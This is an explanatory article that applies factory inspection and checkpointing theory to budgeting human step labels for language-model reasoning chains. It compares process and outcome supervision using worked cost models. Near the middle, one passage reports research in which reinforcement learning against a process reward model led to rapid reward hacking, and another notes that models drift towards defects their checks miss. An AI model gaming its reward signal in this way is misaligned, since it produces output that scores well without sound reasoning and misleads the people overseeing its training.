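# Where to spend step-level human labels in long reasoning chains: what production-line inspection theory predicts for process and outcome supervision

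## What do labelling a reasoning chain and inspecting a production line have in common?

A large language model usually solves a hard problem more reliably if it writes out its working before it answers. These written steps form a reasoning chain, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Developers who want sounder chains can pay people to judge individual steps, which is called process supervision. They can also use outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer, and for many mathematical problems a program can do this almost for free. Human judgements of steps are slow and expensive, so developers have to choose which steps people should judge.

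Factory managers had to make a similar decision long before language models existed. An item on a production line goes through a series of stages, any of which may introduce a defect, and an inspector can check it after any stage. Each inspection costs money, and each missed defect usually costs more. Since 1964, operations researchers have published mathematical models of where to place the inspectors.

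### One solution and three kinds of label

Suppose a shop buys 6 boxes of 12 pens for 50 dollars in total, gives away 8 pens and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. A model asked to work out the shop's profit writes the chain below, which has an error in the second step.

| Step | What the model writes | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 boxes of 12 pens make 72 pens. | Right |
| 2 | 72 − 8 = 66 pens are left to sell. | Wrong (64 are left) |
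| 3 | 66 pens at 2 dollars each bring in 132 dollars. | Debatable |
| 4 | 132 − 50 = 82, so the profit is 82 dollars. | Debatable |

A step label marks one step as right or wrong. A first-error label gives the position of the first wrong step, here step 2, or records that there is none. An outcome label marks only the final answer. The true profit is 78 dollars, so the outcome label here is "wrong", but it doesn't show which step went wrong first.

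Steps 3 and 4 are awkward to label because they do correct arithmetic on wrong numbers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite this ambiguity as their reason for recording only the earliest error in *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 solutions with expert annotations. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) resolved it by having annotators mark the first major mistake and counting every step from that point on as incorrect, because the label meant "the steps so far are correct". A mistake was major if the step stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right solution.

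In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) also stopped labelling each solution at its first wrong step, partly to keep costs down. They argue that without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway. By that argument, a first-error label takes about as much human effort as an outcome label, and outcome labels take less effort only when there is an answer key.

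If step 3 instead reads "66 pens at 2 dollars each bring in 128 dollars", the two errors cancel, the chain ends at 78 dollars, and the outcome label is "right". Such chains are common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems. Uesato and colleagues measured errors of this kind separately because wrong answers can be filtered out with an answer key, while bad reasoning that leads to a right answer is much harder to filter out.

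### How labels reach the model

People cannot read every chain that a model writes, so developers use human labels to train a second model to score them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels to score a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get a score for the chain. If a PRM gave the four steps about the pens probabilities of 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60 of being correct, the chain would score about 0.04. Either kind of reward model can pick the best of many candidate solutions or supply the reward in further training. To train their PRM, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly eleven per solution.

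Computation can replace some of that labour. A rollout is a completion sampled from a partial chain. If we cut the pen solution after step 1 and let the model finish it eight times, perhaps seven rollouts reach 78 dollars. If we cut it after step 2, perhaps one does, because it happens to redo the subtraction correctly. A Monte Carlo label is a step label computed from the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. It requires a known right answer and a lot of computing, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. It measures the chance that this particular model will reach the right answer from that step, rather than whether the step is correct. Some researchers use the name PRM for models that estimate that chance, which continues to cause confusion.

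Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses no step labels. The model generates many chains, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the chains with correct answers more probable. In one version, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept all those with the right answer and trained the model further on them. This filter would have kept the pen solution, because its two errors cancel and its final answer is right.

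### The production line

The simplest line in the inspection literature is serial: material passes through one workstation after another. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies*, describe the choices that follow. After every operation the manager may inspect or not. A good item moves on. An item that the inspector rejects goes to scrap or back for repair, or a good one takes its place. A bad item that nobody inspects moves on as well, and the later stages spend labour and material on it. If it passes every check and reaches the user it is an escape, and the firm pays for it in warranty claims or penalties. The bill to be minimised is therefore

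total cost = cost of checks + cost of scrap and repair + cost of escapes.

A firm that inspects only finished goods pays for few inspections, but it has already paid the full cost of producing every item it scraps. Inspecting earlier costs more in inspections but reduces the loss on each rejected item. Software built from language models faces the same trade-off. *Sherlock* (2025) examines workflows in which the output of one model call feeds the next, and notes that verifying only the last output misses the chance to correct errors early, while verifying every output adds overhead at each step. A single automatic verifier, applied to a single output, raised its cost by up to 53.2 times.

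Errors also compound in the same way in production lines and reasoning chains. If each of n stages goes wrong independently with probability g, and no errors are corrected, the share of items that come out error-free is (1 − g)^n. With a 1% error rate and 100 stages, that share is about 37%, so even a very good process needs checks once it is long enough.

| Production line | Reasoning chain | How well they match |
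|---|---|---|
| Stage | Step | Well, once someone has fixed where a step ends |
| Defect | Error in a step | **Doubtful:** a later step may correct the error or make it irrelevant |
| Inspection after a stage | Step label | **Doubtful:** many classical models assume a faultless inspector |
| Inspection cost | Label cost, mostly the annotator's time | Fairly well |
| Final inspection | Outcome label | Well where an answer key exists |
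| Downstream processing | Further generation | Well: both spend resources on spoilt work |
| Scrap or repair | Dropping the chain, or generating again from the last right step | Well |
| Escape | A wrong solution that the user accepts | Well, if "wrong" includes bad reasoning under a right answer |
| The process that makes the items | The model that writes the chains | **Doubtful:** the model learns from its labels |

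Two of the better matches need some care. A factory stage has a physical boundary, whereas the boundary of a reasoning step depends on formatting. Zheng and colleagues found that some models split their solutions into short fragments and others into long paragraphs, so they had to re-divide all the solutions before annotation. Label costs also add up less neatly than inspection costs. An inspector at the seventh station can measure a part without having watched the first six operations, but someone who labels the seventh step of a proof generally has to read the first six, and could label those too at little extra cost.

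### Earlier comparisons

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares the two literatures by matching the condition of the workpiece to the partial solution, the machine setting to the next reasoning step, and the metrology device to the human annotator or automatic verifier. Emadi also considers labelling every k-th step, a scheme between labelling every step and labelling none, much as a plant might inspect after every k-th station. The budget also resembles a factory's. For n chains with m intermediate checks each, it is B = n(c_out + m·c_insp), where c_out is the cost of judging one outcome and c_insp the cost of one check. Classical models minimize the combined cost of inspections and missed defects, while Emadi asks how many chains one must observe before a failure at the end can be traced to the step that caused it. The classical cost results still have to be carried over to human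 labels.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) draws on reliability engineering, where researchers calculate how often to inspect railway tracks and drains, to work out when an AI agent should pause for its user's approval. In a study with 48 participants, pauses at the calculated points cut task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. These checks help correct the current task but produce no training labels, so they affect how much downstream work is wasted and hardly at all what a model learns.

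Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, arrived at something very like a classical inspection model without mentioning factories in their introduction. Let m(t) be the share of work that is already wrong when it reaches step t, g the chance that a step itself goes wrong, and ρ the chance that a check catches an inherited error. Then

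m(t+1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) m(t).

If g is 5% and the work starts clean, about 40% of it is wrong after ten steps without checks, and the share approaches 100% in the long run. With a check at every step that catches half of the inherited errors, the share settles at about 9.5%. The paper tests the recursion only in simulations that contain no language model, so the agreement it reports confirms its algebra but doesn't show whether real chains behave this way.

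### Three doubtful matches

Anand and Singh's equation assumes defect persistence, meaning that an early error remains in the work until the end unless a check catches and removes it. This is true of a hole drilled in the wrong place, but it may not be true of a wrong subtraction, which a later step can redo. When *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted wrong numbers in grade-school solutions, accuracy dropped by about 15% for an error at the second step and about 52% for an error at the fourth and last step.

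Signal persistence is a separate condition, which holds if a later check can still detect an early error that remains in the work. Even when the error remains, a reader who sees only "the profit is 82 dollars" and has no answer key cannot detect it. Emadi argues that the classical literature takes signal persistence for granted by assuming that enough final inspections will eventually reveal the quality of any stage, and that this assumption fails in long processes.

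Checkers also make mistakes. A false alarm (type I error) rejects good work, and a miss (type II error) accepts bad work. Of the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classify by inspector accuracy, 32 assume an inspector who makes neither error. That assumption is unrealistic for people who label mathematics. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training but still hesitated so much over competition problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions they had labelled, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Among the solutions that remained, the first three annotators all named the same step in 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, while they all agreed on 95.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions. Annotators disagreed most on the difficult, faulty chains, where labels would be most valuable.

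The last doubt concerns the purpose of a check, which can be screening or diagnosis. Screening removes bad items, while diagnosis finds the cause of the defects so that somebody can fix it. Mandroli and colleagues stress that screening improves what customers receive but does not change the process that made it, and they found little overlap between research on the two. Step labels can serve either purpose. Lightman and colleagues used theirs for screening. They left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged and used the PRM to choose among its attempts. When a PRM supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its scores change the model, so a single label can affect every chain the model writes afterwards.

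That makes a label potentially worth far more than an inspection, which saves one item. It also creates a risk that the classical models leave out. Unlike a drill press, a model under training can drift towards the defects that its checks miss. Gadetsky and colleagues found that reinforcement learning against a PRM trained on human labels was prone to rapid reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce patterns that score well, whether or not its reasoning improves.

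## Where does the classical theory put inspections?

With learning left out, the manager's problem is small enough to solve exactly, and the solution yields a first prediction for human labels.

### A line with error-free checks

*Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration* (Penn and Raviv, 2004) describes a standard version of the problem. An item passes through N stages in a fixed order. Stage i costs c_i and has a known, constant chance of spoiling a good item, whatever happened at the other stages. After any stage, the manager can install a check that costs s per item. The check covers every item, never makes a mistake and detects defects from all earlier stages. Items that fail go to scrap. A bad item that reaches the customer costs K, the escape cost.

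The manager wants the lowest expected cost per item started:

expected cost = processing + checks + K × (chance of an escape).

Scrap is not listed separately because the processing cost already includes it. Penn and Raviv also count the capital cost of each station and the cost of items waiting in queues, but we can ignore both for now.

Two of the assumptions are strong. The first is that a check detects defects from every earlier stage, which requires signal persistence. Penn and Raviv note that other researchers assume a station detects only defects from the operation just before it. The second is that inspection is error-free, which Penn and Raviv defend by arguing that high-volume plants mostly use very reliable automated vision systems. An answer key is similarly reliable for checking the answer, but human annotators are not, and their mistakes change the results.

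### Finding the cheapest plan

If a manager can choose whether to inspect after each stage, a line of N stages has 2^N possible plans. For 100 stages that is about 10^30, far too many to try one by one. But if inspections are error-free, every item that passes one is good, so its future depends only on the stage it has reached. The manager therefore needs to track only one number, the last inspected stage.

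Let q_ij be the probability that an item that was good after stage i is still good after stage j. If each stage spoils a good item with probability g, then q_ij = (1 − g)^(j − i). Let W(i) be the expected cost still to come for an item that has just passed a check after stage i. The manager can put the next check after some later stage j, which costs

c_(i+1) + … + c_j + s + q_ij × W(j),

or let the item run to the end without another check, which costs

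c_(i+1) + … + c_N + K × (1 − q_iN).

W(i) is the smallest of these amounts. Nothing remains to pay after a check at the last stage, so W(N) = 0, and the manager can work backwards from there to W(0), the cost of the best plan for the whole line. This method is called dynamic programming. Mandroli and colleagues found it in 23 of the 58 inspection papers they surveyed, more than any other method.

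The same calculation can be treated as a search for the shortest route on a map. The map has a point for the start of the line, one for each stage and one for the customer. An arrow from i to j means that the next check after i comes at j, and its length is the cost of that stretch multiplied by the share of items that survive to i. Every plan is a route from the start to the customer, and the cheapest plan is the shortest route. A line of 100 stages has 5,151 arrows. The number of arrows grows with the square of the number of stages, and Penn and Raviv prove that the computing time does too. On a desktop computer of the time, their program placed the checks on a line of 1,000 machines in a fraction of a second.

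The route picture goes back to the 1960s. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) applies it to lines with both repairable and unrepairable defects, and adds a version for a firm with a limited number of inspectors. *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968), a master's thesis that White supervised, handles this limit by stacking one copy of the map for each inspector. Each check moves the item down to the next copy, so no route can use more checks than there are inspectors. A fixed budget for human labels would limit the routes in much the same way.

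A line of four stages can be worked by hand. Each stage costs 1 and keeps a good item good with probability 0.9, and an escape costs 5. Suppose first that a check costs 0.3. Each row of the table gives the remaining cost after the check named on the left, for each possible next check, with the lowest cost in bold.

| Last check | Next after 1 | Next after 2 | Next after 3 | Next after 4 | No further check |
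|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 3 | | | | **1.30** | 1.50 |
| After stage 2 | | | 2.47 | **2.30** | 2.95 |
| After stage 1 | | 3.37 | 3.35 | **3.30** | 4.36 |
| None yet | 4.27 | **4.16** | 4.25 | 4.30 | 5.72 |

In the top row, one more stage with a check costs 1 + 0.3 = 1.30, while skipping the check costs 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.50. The bottom row uses the rows above it. Stages 1 and 2 with a check after them cost 2.30, and the 81% of items that pass cost a further 2.30 each, so the total is 2.30 + 0.81 × 2.30 = 4.16. The best plan is to check after stages 2 and 4.

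If a check costs 0.5 instead, the best plan changes.

| Plan | Check costs 0.5 | Check costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| After stage 4 only | **4.50** | 4.30 |
| After stages 2 and 4 | 4.53 | **4.16** |
| After every stage | 5.16 | 4.47 |

Checking every stage costs more than the best plan at both prices. Checking nothing costs the most, because about 34% of the items come out defective and each defective item costs 5.

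These are costs per item started. Mandroli and colleagues note that some researchers use the cost per item shipped, or per good item shipped, and that the choice can change the best plan. Here the best plan is the same per item started as per good item shipped, because an error-free check never throws a good item away, so every plan in the table produces 0.656 good items for each one started.

### Why inspect everything or nothing?

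The calculation so far allowed only two options at each stage, inspecting every item or inspecting none. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, also allowed inspecting a fraction of the items. In their model, which scraps defective items, sampling is never needed because the sum of inspection and scrap costs reaches its minimum at an "extreme-point solution", with each stage inspecting either 0% or 100% of items. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, found that, under certain conditions, the best plan is also all or nothing at every stage when the firm replaces defective items in a batch with good ones.

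The reason is that the costs are linear. Suppose the manager in the example pays 0.3 per check and inspects every item after stage 4 and a random half of the items after stage 2. Half of the items then follow the plan that costs 4.16 and half follow the plan that costs 4.30, so the average is 4.23. If the items are alike and the total cost is the sum of the costs of single items, any sampling plan is an average of all-or-nothing plans, so it can't cost less than the cheapest of them. The possible sampling fractions at N stages fill an N-dimensional cube, and the all-or-nothing plans are its corners, hence the phrase "extreme point".

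Trippi observes that a fixed charge for setting up a station makes sampling even less attractive, because the firm pays the full charge however few items it inspects. Sampling can be the better choice if each additional check costs more than the last, for example because inspectors work overtime, or if inspecting one item reveals something about the next. Nearly all the papers in Mandroli and colleagues' survey assume a constant cost per check, which is the assumption that leads to all-or-nothing plans. That assumption suits a label used only to accept or reject one chain, but it suits a training label much less well, because a model probably learns less from the thousandth example of a mistake than from the first.

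### Deming's break-even rule

For a single checkpoint the all-or-nothing result reduces to one comparison. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in his book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through the arithmetic. Let p be the share of defective parts arriving at the checkpoint, k1 the cost of inspecting a part, k2 the cost of repairing the final product if a bad part gets into it, and k the cost of a replacement part. Inspecting everything costs k1 + pk per part. Inspecting nothing costs p(k2 + k). The replacement cost cancels, which leaves the rule:

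inspect everything if p > k1/k2, and nothing if p < k1/k2.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars, so testing would have paid if more than 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in a set, the firm was wasting nearly 18 dollars per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost 500 dollars, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best to check every transaction.

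The rule applies only when the defect rate is stable. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed the rule, but stresses that the process must be under continuous statistical control, with no batches from periods when it had gone wrong. If good and bad batches are mixed, p is an average that describes neither, and the firm would do better to inspect only the bad ones. The same caution applies to a language model whose error rate differs widely between school arithmetic and olympiad problems.

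It also needs a figure for the cost of accepting a defect. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, objects that this cost is hard to estimate because most of it is damage to the firm's reputation. A developer would find it at least as hard to estimate the cost of a wrong proof that a user believes. But this figure matters less for deciding where to check than one might expect.

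### What an early check has to save

Suppose the line already has a reliable check at the end. A bad item that slips past stage R will not reach the customer. It will only use up the remaining processing and the final check before it goes to scrap. Deming's comparison then applies with that waste in place of the escape cost. An extra check after stage R pays if

d_R × (D_R + f) > s,

where d_R is the share of items already spoilt by then, D_R the cost of the remaining stages and f the cost of the final check.

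In the four-stage example, 19% of items are bad after stage 2, and the remaining stages cost 2. When every check costs 0.5, an extra check after stage 2 saves 0.19 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.475, because bad items skip the remaining stages and the later check. That is 0.025 less than the extra check costs, which is the gap between 4.50 and 4.53 before rounding. When every check costs 0.3, the extra check saves 0.437, well above its cost. The two plans break even at a check cost of about 0.47.

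The escape cost K doesn't appear in the inequality. Penn and Raviv make the same point about their model: the penalty for shipping bad items depends only on the last check on the line. If an escape in the example cost 5 million instead of 5, the best plans at both prices would stay the same. A high escape cost justifies a reliable final check. With that check in place, an earlier one is justified only if the work it saves is worth more than the check costs.

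In Trippi's computer runs, a single check after the last stage achieved about 94% of the saving from the best plan, which used four checks. The line had 48 identical stages, each of which ruined 2% of items and gave 5% a repairable defect, and every escape cost 20 dollars. With no inspection, a batch of 1,000 items cost 19,386 dollars. When Trippi allowed only one check, the best place for it was after the last stage, and the cost fell to 4,548 dollars. The four-check plan cost 3,580 dollars.

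Penn and Raviv found similar results in numerical tests on lines of eight machines, each line run at half its maximum rate. Of six lines on which about 80% of items came out good, five needed a single check, after the seventh or eighth machine, and one needed none. On six worse lines, where only about 40% came out good, the best plan always had two checks, one of them at the end. Checking after the seventh machine can be better if the eighth rarely fails, because the firm avoids the cost of running bad items through the eighth machine and misses only the few defects that machine introduces.

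In Trippi's model, more checks are needed along the way if a defect becomes more expensive to repair the longer it stays in the item. But an early repair is wasted if a later stage ruins the item anyway, and the model's condition for adding a check includes that waste as a cost.

### The prediction for human labels

For a reasoning chain, D_R is the cost of generating the remaining steps, and s is the price of a human judgement. Take a mathematics problem with an answer key, so that the final check costs almost nothing. Suppose a human judgement costs a dollar and generating the rest of the chain costs a cent. Stopping the model at step R for a human check would save one cent per chain if every chain were already wrong, and half a cent if half of them were. Screening theory therefore puts the check at the end when finishing a chain is cheap compared with a human label and the final check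 is reliable.

Without an answer key, a person also has to do the final check, and f is no longer negligible. Whether an early check then saves much human effort depends on how the annotator works. The inspector in Trippi's model tests for one type of defect after another and puts the item aside at the first one that is beyond repair, much as an annotator reads a solution and stops at the first wrong step. If each of four steps goes wrong with probability 0.1, an annotator who works this way reads 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 steps on average, whether they read the finished chain in one pass or stop the model after step 2 and return after step 4 to the chains that survived.

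The interruption saves generating 0.38 steps per chain but requires a second visit to 81% of the chains. It is worthwhile only if the fixed cost of a visit, meaning the time to open the task and recall where the chain left off, is below 0.47 times the cost of generating one step. A visit takes a person at least several seconds, and any rereading of the first two steps would add to that, so the interruption will almost never be worthwhile for ordinary chains of text.

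Trippi also proves that an inspector should begin with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to defect probability, because finding a fault makes the remaining tests unnecessary. A person checking a proof has less freedom to choose the order, since step 7 may make no sense to someone who hasn't read steps 1 to 6.

So a check at the end can cover every step, not just the final answer. On a factory line, the timing of a check usually determines what the inspector can see, but a written chain keeps all its steps on the page, so a person can examine step 2 after the model has written step 40. The annotators of *ProcessBench* looked for the first error in finished solutions, which is final inspection in the classical sense, even though they produced labels about individual steps. The theory's prediction concerns when to inspect. The escape cost matters again in the separate decision of how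 closely to inspect the finished chain.

Deming's rule can settle that decision too, if the answer key is the first check and a human reading is the second. The key catches wrong answers, so the only flawed chains left are those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *ProcessBench* reports such reasoning in 3.5% of the chains with right answers on grade-school problems and 51.8% on olympiad problems. Reading every chain that passed the key would therefore pay only if missing a flawed chain cost more than about 29 times as much as a reading on grade-school problems, or about twice as much on olympiad problems. A developer who cares only about the final answer would set the cost of missing such a chain at zero and pay for no readings.

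### When earlier checks pay

The case for checking only at the end weakens as later steps become more expensive. In the four-stage example, adding a check after stage 2 saves money once a stage costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a check. On the 48-stage line, Trippi replaced the uniform processing cost of 20 cents per stage with one that rose from 15 cents at the first stage to 2.50 dollars at the last, and the best number of checks increased from 4 to 18. In a reasoning chain, a step that is a sentence of algebra is far too inexpensive to justify earlier checks on this basis, but a step that launches a long simulation or a laboratory experiment may well be expensive enough.

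Some steps can't be undone, so a final check comes too late to prevent the damage. If an agent sends a payment at step 3 because of a mistake at step 2, an inspection after step 4 can't recover the loss. Such losses belong in D_R, and even small ones can justify an earlier check. In the four-stage example, with checks that cost 0.5 each, the check after stage 2 becomes worthwhile once letting a bad item into stage 3 does additional damage of 0.14, less than a seventh of the cost of a stage.

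Inspecting at the end also loses its advantage if no reliable check is possible there. Trippi mentions assemblies in which a defect is easy to test for until the outer casing goes on and impossible to test for afterwards. If nobody could inspect after stage 4 in the example, the best plan at a check cost of 0.5 would be a single check after stage 3, which would cost 4.59 instead of 4.50. This loss is small, but it grows with the escape cost. If the escape cost rose from 5 to 50, the plan with a final check would still cost 4.50, while the best plan without one would cost 7.87. Losing the final check is worse without signal persistence, because a check near the end then cannot replace the earlier ones. Long proofs without an answer key may be like this.

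Queues are another reason to check early. Penn and Raviv describe four identical machines running close to capacity, each of which spoils 5% of items. A check after the first machine removes only 5% of the items but cuts the expected unfinished work on the line by about 46%, because a queue near capacity shrinks sharply when slightly fewer items join it. On one of their eight-machine lines, with slower machines towards the end, the best number of checks rose from two at half capacity to seven at 95% of capacity. A developer whose processors are fully booked has some of the same reason to abandon bad chains early, but a program would have to do the checking, because waiting for a person would take longer than waiting in the queue.

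These conditions all concern screening, but diagnosis can also call for an earlier check. Emadi describes a wafer line where the final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate measurement costs $50. Emadi still recommends one measurement halfway through the line, because tracing failures to the stage that caused them from the final test alone would take more wafers than the budget allows.

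## How far apart should checks be?

Dynamic programming finds the best plan for a particular line, but it gives no simple rule for how many steps to leave between checks. The literature on long computer runs has such a rule. A failure will probably interrupt a simulation that runs for days on thousands of processors, so the program periodically saves its state and, after a failure, resumes from the last save. *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval* (Young, 1974) calls these saved points checkpoints. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each failure.

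### Crashes

Let W be the work between two saves, C the cost of a save and μ the average amount of work between failures, all in the same units. Saving adds C/W to the cost of each unit of work. A crash comes on average halfway through a stretch, so it destroys W/2 of work, and there is one crash per μ of work. The overhead is therefore about

C/W + W/(2μ).

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

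W = √(2μC).

This is the Young/Daly rule, which *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined. If a save takes 5 minutes and the machine fails once every 24 hours, the rule gives an interval of 120 minutes, and Daly's more exact formula gives 117. The time needed to restart the machine doesn't affect the interval, because every failure adds the same restart time however often the program saves.

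### Silent errors

A crash is obvious, but a model that gets a subtraction wrong just carries on writing. Computers also make silent errors, for example when cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, consider a program that verifies its state just before each save, at a cost of V, so that every save is good. If the verification fails, the program goes back to the previous save and repeats the whole stretch. The overhead becomes

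(V + C)/W + W/μ,

which is smallest at

W = √(μ(V + C)).

The factor of 2 disappears because an error now wastes the whole stretch instead of half of it. The work after the error is useless because it builds on a wrong result. The work before the error was fine, but the verification doesn't show where the error happened, so the program has to repeat that work too.

Young's formula, with its factor 2, applies again if the program can find out where the error happened. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that are detected after a random delay. It proves that if the program keeps all its saves and can identify the last good one, the formula holds to a first approximation however long the average delay is. A first-error label gives a reasoning chain the same advantage, since the model can keep every step before the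 wrong one.

Suppose a model makes an error every 100 steps on average, and verifying and saving together take as much work as generating 4 steps. If a check only shows whether there is an error somewhere since the last check, the best interval is √(100 × 4) = 20 steps, and the overhead is 4/20 + 20/100 = 40%. If the check also locates the first error, the best interval is √(2 × 100 × 4), or about 28 steps, and the overhead falls to 28%. Halving or doubling the 20-step interval raises the overhead only from 40% to about 50%, so the interval doesn't have to be exact.

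For a chain of text, nearly all the work of a check is verification, because the steps are already written down and saving them takes almost no effort. An agent that edits files or a database has to save those too.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the silent-error rule on GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model worked through 16-step chains of arithmetic on very large numbers and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. A program checked each stretch of steps and made no errors. The researchers counted each check as equivalent to generating 1, 4 or 16 steps. For these values, the rule gives intervals of about 4.5, 9 and 18 steps, and the most efficient intervals they tested were 4, 8 and 16. This is good evidence for the rule where a program can check the work, although this arithmetic is much more uniform than a proof.

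### When a check costs 10,000 steps

A human judgement can easily cost more than generating thousands of steps. If a check costs as much as 10,000 steps and the model makes an error every 100 steps, the silent-error rule gives an interval of √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 steps. That interval can't be right, because only about one 1,000-step stretch in 23,000 would be free of errors.

The rule fails here because its derivation assumes that each stretch contains at most one error and that the second attempt succeeds. Both assumptions are reasonable only if the interval is much shorter than the average distance between errors. Daly attaches a similar condition to Young's rule. With a 5-minute save and a failure every 15 minutes, Young's rule gives an interval of 12 minutes and Daly's more exact formula gives about 9, and in Daly's simulations the simple model's estimates of total running time were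 far off.

The remedy is to compare total costs directly. For a chain of n steps with a check after every k steps, Zhao and colleagues derive the expected cost

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k),

where c is the cost of a check and ε the chance of an error at each step. There are n/k stretches, each attempt at a stretch costs k + c, and a stretch needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. The table applies the formula to a chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate. Costs are in steps of generation.

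| Steps between checks | Check costs 4 | Check costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 | 1,010,000 |
| 10 | 155 | 111,000 |
| 20 | **147** | 61,300 |
| 50 | 179 | 33,200 |
| 100 (end only) | 284 | **27,600** |

With the cheap check, 20 steps is the best of these intervals. The exact optimum is 18 steps, which costs almost the same. With the expensive check, the best plan is a single check at the end.

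On longer chains the best interval levels off at about 99 steps. The cost of generation hardly matters there, so the best plan uses the fewest checks, counting those on failed attempts. A chain of 1,000 steps would cost about 276,000 with a check every 100 steps and about 255 million with the single check that the square-root rule recommends. Daly found the same levelling off when saving work to protect against crashes. Once a save takes at least twice the average time between crashes, the best interval between saves is that average.

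When a check takes far more work than generating a step, first-error labels reduce the number of checks needed. For the 100-step chain with one check at the end, the average falls from 2.7 checks to 2.0 because the model restarts from the first wrong step. This reduces the expected work from the equivalent of 27,600 steps to about 20,300. A second check halfway would add work equivalent to 10,000 steps and save the model from generating about 25. On very long chains, first-error labels raise the best interval between checks from about 99 steps to about 460.

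So far we have assumed that every check costs the same, but a person takes longer to read 40 steps than 4. Zhao and colleagues show that if the cost of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best plan is to check after every step. Checking longer stretches saves nothing on checking, and more work is wasted after each error. However, this result applies to a checker who always reads the whole stretch and reports only whether it is right. For an annotator who stops at the first wrong step, frequent checks only add visits, as in the four-step example of the previous section.

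### Cheap verifications between saves

If verifying costs much less than saving, it can pay to verify several times before each save, so that the program notices an error sooner. Suppose it verifies three times per stretch, at one third, at two thirds and at the end. An error is equally likely to fall in any third, so it costs one third, two thirds or all of the stretch, which averages two thirds. The overhead is then

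(3V + C)/W + 2W/(3μ).

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues compare the minimum of this expression with the minimum for one verification per save. The two extra verifications are worthwhile if V is at most C/3.

Suppose that, of the 4 steps that verifying and saving take together in the earlier example, verifying takes V = 0.4 and saving takes C = 3.6. With one verification per save, the overhead is 40%. With three, the overhead is lowest, at about 36%, when the program verifies every 9 steps and saves every 27. Aupy and colleagues show that with m evenly spaced verifications per save, an error loses on average (m + 1)/(2m) of the stretch between saves. This is the whole stretch when m = 1 and approaches half, the same as for a crash, as m grows. Minimising the overhead with their expression gives m = √(C/V), which is exactly 3 in this example.

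This condition rarely holds for a written chain, because saving text costs almost nothing. But the same arithmetic applies when a cheap check supplements an expensive one. Let H, which replaces V + C, be the cost of a thorough check at the end of each stretch. Adding two cheap checks within each stretch is worthwhile if each costs at most a quarter of H and they catch every error.

Few cheap checks are that good. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks on the explicit equations in a chain. These need little enough computation to run while the model writes, and they don't require a second model. A check on equations would catch 72 − 8 = 66 in the pen problem, but not a correct subtraction of the wrong number. If each of two cheap checks catches half of the errors it could catch, they are worth using only if each costs at most an eighth of H.

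Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that even spacing is no longer best when checks are imperfect, and a small calculation shows why. A single check within a stretch does the most good in the middle, because an earlier check has fewer errors to catch and a later one saves less work. Two perfect checks in the middle would catch the same errors, so they work better at one third and two thirds of the way through. Two weak checks overlap less, because the second can catch what the first missed, so they should stay closer to the middle. If each independently catches half of the errors before it, the best places are 40% and 60% of the way through.

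This adjustment gains very little. An error wastes 80% of the stretch with the best placement and 80.6% with even spacing. A developer who isn't sure how good the cheap checks are can therefore space them evenly.

### A line of 100 machines

Factory lines scrap bad items instead of repeating the work, but the best spacing follows a similar rule. Penn and Raviv used their dynamic program to compute the best plans for two lines of 100 machines. Each machine had a 1% chance of spoiling a good item. Each operation and each check cost 1, each escape cost 10, and items waiting in queues also cost money. The machines in one line were all equally fast, while each machine in the other was about 1% slower than the one before.

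At each of 99 production rates, the checks were roughly evenly spaced. The number of checks never fell as the production rate rose, and it was always higher in the line with slower machines towards the end, again because of the queues. Moderate changes in the production rate made little difference to the best plan, especially well below full capacity.

Without queues, the method from the previous section gives the following plans for such a line.

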